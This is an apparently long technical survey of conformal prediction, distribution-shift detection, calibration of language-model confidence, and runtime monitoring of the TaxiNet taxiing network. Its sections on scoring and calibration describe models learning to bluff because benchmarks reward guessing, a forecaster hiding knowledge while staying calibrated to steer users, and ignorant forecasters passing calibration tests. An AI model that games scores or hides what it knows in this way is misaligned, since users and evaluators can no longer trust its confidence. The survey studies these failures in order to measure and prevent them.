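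Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tried the method on 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. They trained a model on white wines to predict a quality rating from chemical measurements, then gave it more white wines followed by all the reds. The wealth began to rise steeply soon after the first red wine and eventually reached about 10⁷⁰. It fell in a control run with only white wines. They ran three martingales on different splits of the data, so the probability of any false alarm at a threshold of 100 was at most 3%.

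How quickly the alarm comes depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues ran a smaller experiment 1,000 times. The median alarm came after 70 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error, 222 when it was the absolute error, and 29 when it measured only how far a wine's chemistry was from that of the training wines. With one combination of model and score, the median was 720, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm in 1,000 red wines. Hallberg Szabadváry later ran a similar test in which the model's average error rose from 0.486 rating points on white wines to 0.814 on reds. The standard martingale took a median of 86 red wines to raise the alarm, and a new version that also bets on changes in the spread of the p-values took 83, so a user would typically have received more than 80 of these worse predictions before any warning.

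The evidence can also help locate the cause. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) ran a general martingale on a well-known set of 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order, and its wealth exceeded 10¹⁸. He then ran one martingale that bet only on changes in the mix of digits and another that bet only on changes in how a given digit looked. The mix martingale gained even more than the general one, so a changing mix could account for all of the original evidence. The appearance martingale reached about 10¹⁰ and began rising among the last 2,007 images, which researchers normally use as the test set.

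### Missed shifts and unnecessary alarms

A martingale's wealth can stay low even when exchangeability fails. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that a martingale started only after the data had changed missed the change, because the new cases resemble one another and their order shows no pattern. Vovk and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the martingale on held-out data from before the change. Starting earlier also helped in the 2021 experiments, but many runs still missed a harmful shift.

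The test can also weaken over time. After a shift, the program adds new cases to the pool it compares later ones with, so the shifted cases gradually stop looking unusual. In one of the wine runs, the wealth stopped growing after roughly 900 reds. Comparing every case with a fixed reference sample prevents this, but a program that bets through a long quiet period still loses wealth and has to win it back. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the median detection delay of an existing fixed-reference method grew about ninefold when 4,000 ordinary cases came before the shift. Their own method sets aside part of the initial wealth for a new bettor at every step, so some of it is always untouched when the shift comes. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they proved that no method with the same kind of limit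 on false alarms can achieve slower growth. In their experiments, it detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases.

Some alarms correctly detect a loss of exchangeability but are useless to the person who receives them, because the prediction sets still meet their coverage target. This can happen because exchangeability is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of people in a medical spending dataset so that the new cases were easier to predict. Coverage rose above its 90% target, yet the standard martingale raised an alarm. Their alternative estimates how the mix of inputs has changed, gives more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones, and then bets against the assumption that this correction is sufficient. It raised no alarm at the harmless change. When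 the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, it needed about 116 cases on average to raise an alarm, while a method that directly tracked how often the sets missed needed about 537.

The first four versions of the *WATCH* paper omitted an assumption from the theorem behind this method, namely that new data may depend on the values of earlier data but not on their order. A counterexample with three observations shows that the theorem fails without this assumption, so a sound proof checker would have rejected any proof of the original statement. The correction does not affect the experiments, but it shows that a guarantee can depend on an assumption nobody has listed.

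Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found a setting in which false alarms are almost certain. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and issue a new forecast at every step. The outcomes for two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed and set the alarm threshold so that, on average, at most 3 of 60 runs should cross it. Only 2 or 3 runs crossed it when every forecast had fresh outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when the outcomes overlapped.

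On real data, all 180 runs crossed the alarm threshold, compared with at most 9 expected under exchangeability. The scores were in fact not exchangeable, but the forecasts were often not getting worse when an alarm occurred. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scoring model was correct. On the real data, it cut the share of crossings from more than 60% to less than 5%.

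### Average coverage and individual cases

Even if exchangeability holds, coverage is an average and, like calibration, can hide frequent errors in a small group. Suppose the sets contain the true answer for 95% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and for 45% of everyone else. The average coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25.

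A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind, as Vovk showed in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. If one of the inputs is continuous, such as an exact hormone level, the data will almost never include anyone with the new patient's value. The data therefore can't rule out that people with that value respond to treatment differently from people with similar values. To guarantee coverage in every such case, a method must report ranges whose expected length is infinite.

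Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude solution is to use ranges that cover 99.5% of all patients. At most 0.5% then get a wrong range, and even if they all belonged to the same tenth of patients, that group's error rate would be 5%. They proved that, with continuous inputs, no method can do much better. Their theorem implies that the average range must be at least 95% as long as the shortest ranges that cover 99.5% of patients. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, ranges with 99.5% coverage are 43% wider than ranges with 95% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group down to 1% of patients would require 99.95% coverage overall and ranges 78% wider.

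The practical response is to name the groups in advance. In the simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, the program computes a separate threshold for each group. The badly served tenth in the example would get a higher threshold and larger sets, and its coverage would rise to 90%. But each person can belong to only one group, so a bank could not separately protect the self-employed and people under 25 if some customers are both.

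Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. Their method adjusts the threshold according to all the groups to which a person belongs. One version uses some randomness and gives exactly the target coverage in every listed group. The version without randomness keeps the coverage of a group G between 1 − a and

1 − a + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(G)),

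where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 10 groups, 9,999 held-out cases and a 90% target, a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets between 90% and 91%. With 999 cases the upper limit is 100%, so the formula no longer rules out needlessly large sets for that group.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on the answer as well as the inputs, and to groups that an example can partly belong to. In tests on income prediction and toxic comment detection, its coverage within groups was closer to the target than that of the other methods tested. All of these guarantees apply only to groups that someone has listed.

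### Prediction sets for language models

Multiple-choice questions suit conformal prediction because a program can score every possible answer. Free text is harder because it has no fixed list of answers. Some researchers build prediction sets from several generated texts or remove doubtful claims from a single text, but the clearest evidence about failures comes from tasks with fixed answers.

One risk is that users' questions differ from those in the held-out sample. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to held-out questions that are close in meaning to those users now ask. It measures closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, its coverage under such shifts was consistently better than standard conformal prediction's. The method depends on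 the weights being roughly right. Such weighting also generally assumes that only the mix of questions has changed, and that the model would still score any particular question as before.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with a population whose mix of groups changes in an unknown way. A classifier estimates which group each case comes from. The guarantee requires those estimates to be right on average, and some versions require this across many overlapping subsets of cases. On artificial data, the method reached its target where standard conformal prediction failed. The advantage was smaller on a language task, where both methods came close to the target on average but the standard method's results varied more.

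Coverage can fall far below its target even when the questions stay the same. Operators often change a model's temperature, which controls how strongly it concentrates probability on its most likely answers, or its quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested 8 small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, under 12 combinations of these settings. At a low temperature with strong quantization and a target of 90%, coverage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 90.2% when the program had computed the threshold under the same settings. It averaged 63.9% with thresholds from the other 11 combinations, and the worst of those thresholds gave 50.8%.

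In the example from the start of this section, the model gave A 0.70 and B 0.20 at a temperature of 1, and the threshold admitted every answer with at least 0.15. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares all four probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A then has about 0.92 and B about 0.07, so the set shrinks from {A, B} to {A}. If B is correct, the program now misses it, and the smaller set makes the model look more certain.

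Mismatched settings reduced coverage more on some tasks than on others. On a set of common-sense questions, average coverage with mismatched settings was 82.7%. On MobileActions, in which a model chooses functions to call on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, although 6 of the 8 models still fell below it with the worst threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule that predicts which change of settings will reduce coverage most, so good results on one task are weak evidence about another.

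The text around a question can affect coverage as much as the settings do. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that answered alone and found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw other models agree on a wrong answer.

Giving more weight to similar questions cannot repair either failure, because the questions have not changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead computed a threshold for every combination of settings and used the largest. This brought coverage back to the target in nearly all of their tests, but made the sets larger. An operator who knows the settings in advance only needs to compute the threshold under those settings. A program can then compare the recorded settings with the current ones before the first question arrives. A martingale that bets on prediction errors would have to wait for the correct answers, which the operator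 of a language model may never receive.

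## Language models that state how confident they are

For free text, systems report a prediction set less often than a single number for how likely the answer is to be right. A user can get this number from a language model in four main ways, which measure different things.

### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This takes almost no extra computation, but companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities. In free text, the probability is also divided among different wordings of the same answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons in writing before it answers has usually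 settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the request.

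A program can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, and the disagreement correctly suggests that the model was guessing. But when they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3, and the right answer is 1. A model can make the same mistake consistently, so agreement doesn't show that an answer is right. Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation as one, and when the answers are free text, another program has to decide which ones mean the same thing.

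The fourth method is a *probe*, a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether an answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run, but to build one, a developer needs access to the network's internals and a collection of questions and answers, with each answer already marked right or wrong. The probe may fail on questions unlike those in the collection.

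### Why guessing pays

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched the model's accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

They argue that the scoring is partly to blame. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In four of the ten, the grader was itself a language model, which may mark a bluff as correct. Letting a model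 search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

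p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper's text gives 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above two thirds.) A model that is 80% confident gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60% confident loses 0.6 points and should abstain. At exactly 75%, three right answers and one wrong one cancel out.

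A checker can use this rule without asking the model for a probability. It poses the same questions at several thresholds and records how many answers are right, wrong or missing. With t = 0.9, more than 90% of a well-calibrated model's answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this property *behavioral calibration*. The checker has to count missing answers because a model that always abstains makes no errors.

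Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such penalties because developers compete on those benchmarks. A separate test for false claims would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Their argument explains why a model would learn to guess, but it does not measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from test scores.

### Training for calibrated confidence

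Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning uses the same right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score, the squared-error penalty from the first section. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

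p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting q = p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this second property. It penalises a wrong answer by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to being wrong. Combined with one point for a right answer, it gives an honest 50% guess an expected reward of about −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

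Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares their method with several ways of getting confidence scores from a model trained only to answer correctly. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

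| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, second language model as judge | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence, stated number | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

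The ordinarily trained model answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its calibration error of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. Training with the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and left accuracy only slightly lower, at 62.1%. It also worked better than adding the second language model, which was as large as the first and so greatly increased the computation needed to run the system. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The token probabilities were far too high, but on HotpotQA they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method did.

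Other methods use similar incentives. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for medical diagnosis, Stangel and colleagues treat confidence as a bet on the answer, with large gains for being confidently right and large losses for being confidently wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. The proofs behind such methods apply to a model that has fully optimised the reward, which real training may not produce, and they do not cover new kinds of questions.

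The reward also depends on the quality of the answer key. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer that fails to match may be a valid one missing from the key. A model trained this way learns to predict how often its answers match the key, rather than how often they are true, which is what a user wants to know.

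### Measurements in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four choices each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known books. A fourth group was practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and lower is better.

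Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though a single person is a weak baseline.

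On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. This underconfidence is less dangerous than the weaker models' overconfidence on questions about wording and space. The test counted refusals as random guesses at 25%, and most refusals on book questions concerned copyright, so some models' scores partly reflect their policies on quoting. Developers have since released newer models, and 200 multiple-choice questions provide little evidence about confidence in long answers.

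*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Verdicts agreed with stated confidence more closely in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in GPT-4.1 and other older models. This is evidence that a model's verdict and stated confidence are consistent with each other, but both can still be wrong.

### A calibrated forecaster may know nothing

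Suppose it rains every other day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0%, and is always right, with one who says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which is 0 for both forecasters, and a *refinement* part, which measures how much the outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. The refinement part is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

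On HotpotQA, a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. The new reward lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, so always stating that figure would have achieved most of the improvement. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and always stating that number would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence did help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, for which the constant score is 0.208, and scored 0.105. Measured by improvement over the constant score, the volunteer was considerably better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt.

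A forecaster who knows more than the user can also hide that knowledge while staying calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest, and a user acts on anything above 60%. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the user acts on half the answers. If it states 70% for all of them, it is still calibrated, but the user acts on every one. A calibration test cannot detect this omission. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses forecasters who blur their forecasts in this way and still pass such a test.

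A forecaster can even pass with no knowledge of the subject. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example, a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps two running totals, one of the stated probabilities and one of the rainy days. The next forecast is 0% if the first total is higher, 100% if it is lower, and 50% if they are equal. The totals never differ by more than half a day, whatever the weather, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain.

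A full calibration test checks each stated probability separately, and no fixed forecasting rule can pass it on every sequence of outcomes. For example, if it rained whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence. This holds even if the weather depends on all past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the random choice the forecaster is about to make.

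Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) explains the proof as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to announce the probabilities from which it would draw the weather, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest value on a fine scale and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory says that, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who can guarantee a result after seeing the opponent's random strategy can also guarantee it by choosing a random strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that works against any weather and can choose it without knowing any meteorology.

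More detailed checks do not solve the problem. If the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on both odd and even days. A checker can expose it by looking only at days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But in 2003, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, pass every such check that a computer program could carry out.

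Sandroni proved a still more general result that year. If a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes and, at least 95% of the time, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some random strategy can pass it at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the subject. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely each one is, because a random choice among tests that meet the condition is itself a test that meets it.

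Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can continue indefinitely, as long as they use only forecasts the forecaster has made. A test can avoid this result if the forecaster must state in advance what the forecast would be after every possible history, including those that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test*. This requirement would be unreasonable for a weather forecaster, but a checker with a copy of a program can run it on any history. Time is a greater obstacle, as Foster and Vohra note that one test of this type may need an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

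These theorems are not evidence that language models cheat in this way. The strategies depend on the outcomes of earlier forecasts, which a model taking a test usually doesn't see. However, a model can pass by stating its average accuracy every time if it has a rough estimate of that average, which training can supply.

### Tests that require computing power

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed how much this matters with a test based on prime factors. The test treats the outcomes, a string of zeros and ones, as a number followed by a list of factors. The forecaster fails if the list is right and the probability they gave to those factors, once the number was known, was below, say, 1%. Otherwise, the forecaster passes.

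A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because the test fails them only when something with a probability below 1% has happened. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster has to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 1%. Anyone could then find the factors of a large number by drawing a few hundred random lists according to those forecasts and multiplying out each list. No known method can factor large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, and much of modern encryption depends on this. The test itself is fast, since multiplying factors and checking that they are prime is easy.

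Fortnow and Vohra also describe a fast test that would require the ignorant forecaster to solve even harder problems. They conclude that Sandroni's result probably has little relevance to practical forecasting programs. That seems too optimistic for calibration, which simple programs can achieve without knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra's tests also detect ignorance only when the outcomes encode the solution to a hard problem, which rainfall and exam questions rarely do. Foster and Vohra draw a more useful lesson, that people should be sceptical when a forecaster vastly more complicated than a simple test passes it. This applies to large language models, which have billions of parameters, when they pass a calibration test that takes a few lines of code.

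### Comparing one forecaster with another

A proper score such as the Brier score can't show on its own whether a forecaster is good, because the best achievable score depends on how noisy the events are. A score of 0.21 is the best achievable if every case is a coin toss with a 70% chance of heads, but it is poor if someone could have predicted each outcome. The noise is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, so the difference between two forecasters' scores is informative if there are enough cases.

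Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test in 2008, which checks whether each forecaster remains calibrated once the other's forecasts are known. Suppose it rains on alternate days. On the days when the first forecaster said 100%, the second said 50% and it always rained, so the second fails. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, an ignorant forecaster has no strategy that is sure to pass such a test. The test works when at least one forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none is, they can all pass some comparative tests, so passing one does not prove that a forecaster is informed.

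Poor calibration is also easy to correct without changing the model. If a model's answers at "95%" have been right 70% of the time, a program can replace the 95% with 70%, which cuts the Brier score on those answers from 0.2725 to 0.21. Foster and Hart describe a more general method, *calibeating*, which replaces each forecast with the average outcome so far in cases where the original forecaster gave the same forecast. In the long run, the new score is no worse than the original forecaster's refinement score. The program cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them all the same number, so developers have to improve refinement in the model itself.

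The choice of score can change how models rank. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a well-calibrated forecaster remains well calibrated under every bounded proper score. But it also gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters where one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper score. Every decision that depends on a forecast has its own proper score, which is the loss from acting on the forecast. A hospital that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a doctor needs a model that puts answers on the correct side of 90%, so it may prefer a different model from the one with the lowest Brier score.

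## An aircraft taxiing system whose assumptions are checked while it runs

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller turns each estimate into a steering command. Calibration shows how often the estimates are wrong, but not which errors are harmless and which take the aircraft off the taxiway. In 2023, researchers used a program to work out which sequences of estimates are safe, given the design of the other components. The disclosed assumption is that the network will produce only safe sequences, and a monitor checks this while the system runs.

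TaxiNet outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The safety rule is that the distance never exceeds 8 metres and the angle never exceeds 35 degrees.

### Why nobody can verify the network directly

Tools for verifying neural networks can prove statements such as "for every input in this set, the output lies in this range". The rule "stay on the taxiway" concerns the aircraft's position, but the network's input is an image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 colour values, so the rule does not have this form. Nobody can specify exactly which images show a taxiway from two metres left of the line in every kind of weather and light. Each steering command changes the next image, so a proof would have to cover the camera, network, controller and aircraft over many steps. TaxiNet also has 24 layers, while existing tools can handle only networks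 of modest size.

Some researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test case in which the generator and controller form a single network with only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead models how an image changes geometrically with the system's state. Both approaches make a proof feasible, but the proof covers only images that the generator or the geometric model can produce.

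### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling images at all. They replaced the camera and network with a component that may output any estimate at any time, and analysed the controller together with a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The coarsest version has three position bands, with the centre band reaching 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and three headings, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. The controller follows this table:

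| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left band | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre band | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right band | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

In the motion model, an aircraft that is heading straight and turns right moves one band to the right and then points right. From there, a left turn straightens it, going straight moves it another band to the right, and another right turn takes it past 35 degrees. Left turns work the same way.

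The system is safe in this model if every estimate is correct, but not if the estimates can be anything. A program then computes the restriction that would make it safe:

1. It explores every possible combination of estimates, commands and movements, and marks the states in which the aircraft breaks the safety rule.
2. It works backwards and marks every state from which the aircraft could break the rule before another estimate arrives, because no estimate could then prevent it.
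3. It groups the states that a monitor could not tell apart from the estimates alone. If any state in a group has a mark, the program marks the whole group.
4. It removes everything it has marked. The sequences of estimates that remain possible form the assumption.

The result is the *weakest assumption* that a monitor can check from estimates alone, because it rules out a sequence only if that sequence could lead to a violation. Requiring every estimate to be correct would also make the system safe, but would rule out many harmless errors.

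With three position bands, the controller and motion model have 99 states. The assumption has 7, and computing it took 0.08 seconds on a laptop. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption 301, and the computation took 82 seconds. In all seven versions that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, the number of states in the assumption is three times the number of bands, minus two. This is the number of combinations of band and heading that the aircraft can safely reach, since it cannot enter the leftmost band while pointing right or the rightmost band while pointing left. The monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from a known starting position, without observing the taxiway, because each estimate determines a command and each command determines the next position in the motion model.

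### A sequence the monitor accepts and one it rejects

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre band, heading straight, and the network produces these four estimates:

| Estimate | Command | Position after the command, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | Go straight | Centre, heading straight |
| Centre, heading left | Turn right | Right band, heading right |
| Right band, heading right | Turn left | Right band, heading straight |
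| Centre, heading straight | Go straight | Right band, heading straight |

The monitor accepts the sequence even though the second and fourth estimates are wrong, because the aircraft stays on the taxiway. At the third estimate, the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right. If that estimate were "centre, heading straight", the controller would go straight and take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the monitor would reject the estimate and abort the run before the controller could act on it.

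The program can also produce a rule that lists the safe estimates for each true position. If the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, the safe estimates are "right band, heading right", "right band, heading straight" and "centre, heading right", because all three lead to a left turn. Testers can apply this rule to single labelled images, and it is more lenient than requiring the correct estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using such rules to help write requirements for the network.

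A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, confirmed that the monitored system never breaks the safety rule in the model. However, the monitor often stops the aircraft, and the probability that it has aborted a run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The paper's error rates, which come from 11,108 images, allow a rough calculation of how often this happens. The first estimate has a 29% chance of causing a right turn, mainly because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one in 30% of images. The aircraft then needs a left turn, and the next estimate has a 26% chance of not producing one. Including the rarer case of a mistaken left turn, the monitor aborts about 7.7% of runs by the second estimate and about half by the tenth.

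Aborting is also safe only if the aircraft can still stop in time. The rejected estimate above arrives when the aircraft is already in the right band and pointing towards the edge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers specify, for each monitored assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event.

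### Using measured error rates

The monitor protects against arbitrary errors, but developers may also want to know how often the system would fail without it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and network with a table of measured error rates. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right, so the table lists probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. With position divided into five bands, the network got the position right in 62.4% of all images and the heading right in 70.0%.

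They also tested a guard that checks the activity inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. It passed 82.1% of the images, and on those the network got 65.8% of positions and 76.0% of headings right. The system takes a new picture whenever the guard rejects one, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, and aborts were very rare. But the model gives every new picture the same 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is only about 3 in 100 million. If the guard rejects a picture because the lens is dirty, it will probably reject the next nine as well.

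Calculating the failure probability over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. A calculation that also accounted for uncertainty in the measured error rates could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours. Both calculations assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the last assumption matters. They separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then considered an aircraft that was at least 90% likely to start centred and straight, and calculated the highest probability that it would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps as 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table for all images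 gave 30.7%, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

### Combining contracts

TaxiNet's assumption is one half of an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if it delivers G whenever its environment satisfies A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies such contracts to language models that use tools. In its notation, every possible behaviour of the component must lie in G ∪ Ā, where Ā contains the behaviours that violate A. For an agent that handles refunds, A might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and G that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount.

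Contracts combine when the guarantee of one component implies the assumption of the next. For a simplified taxiing system, engineers might write:

- **Camera:** if there is daylight and the lens is clean, the image is clear.
- **Network:** if the image is clear, the estimated position is within 1 metre of the true one.
- **Controller:** if the estimate is within 1 metre and the aircraft starts near the centre line, it stays on the taxiway.

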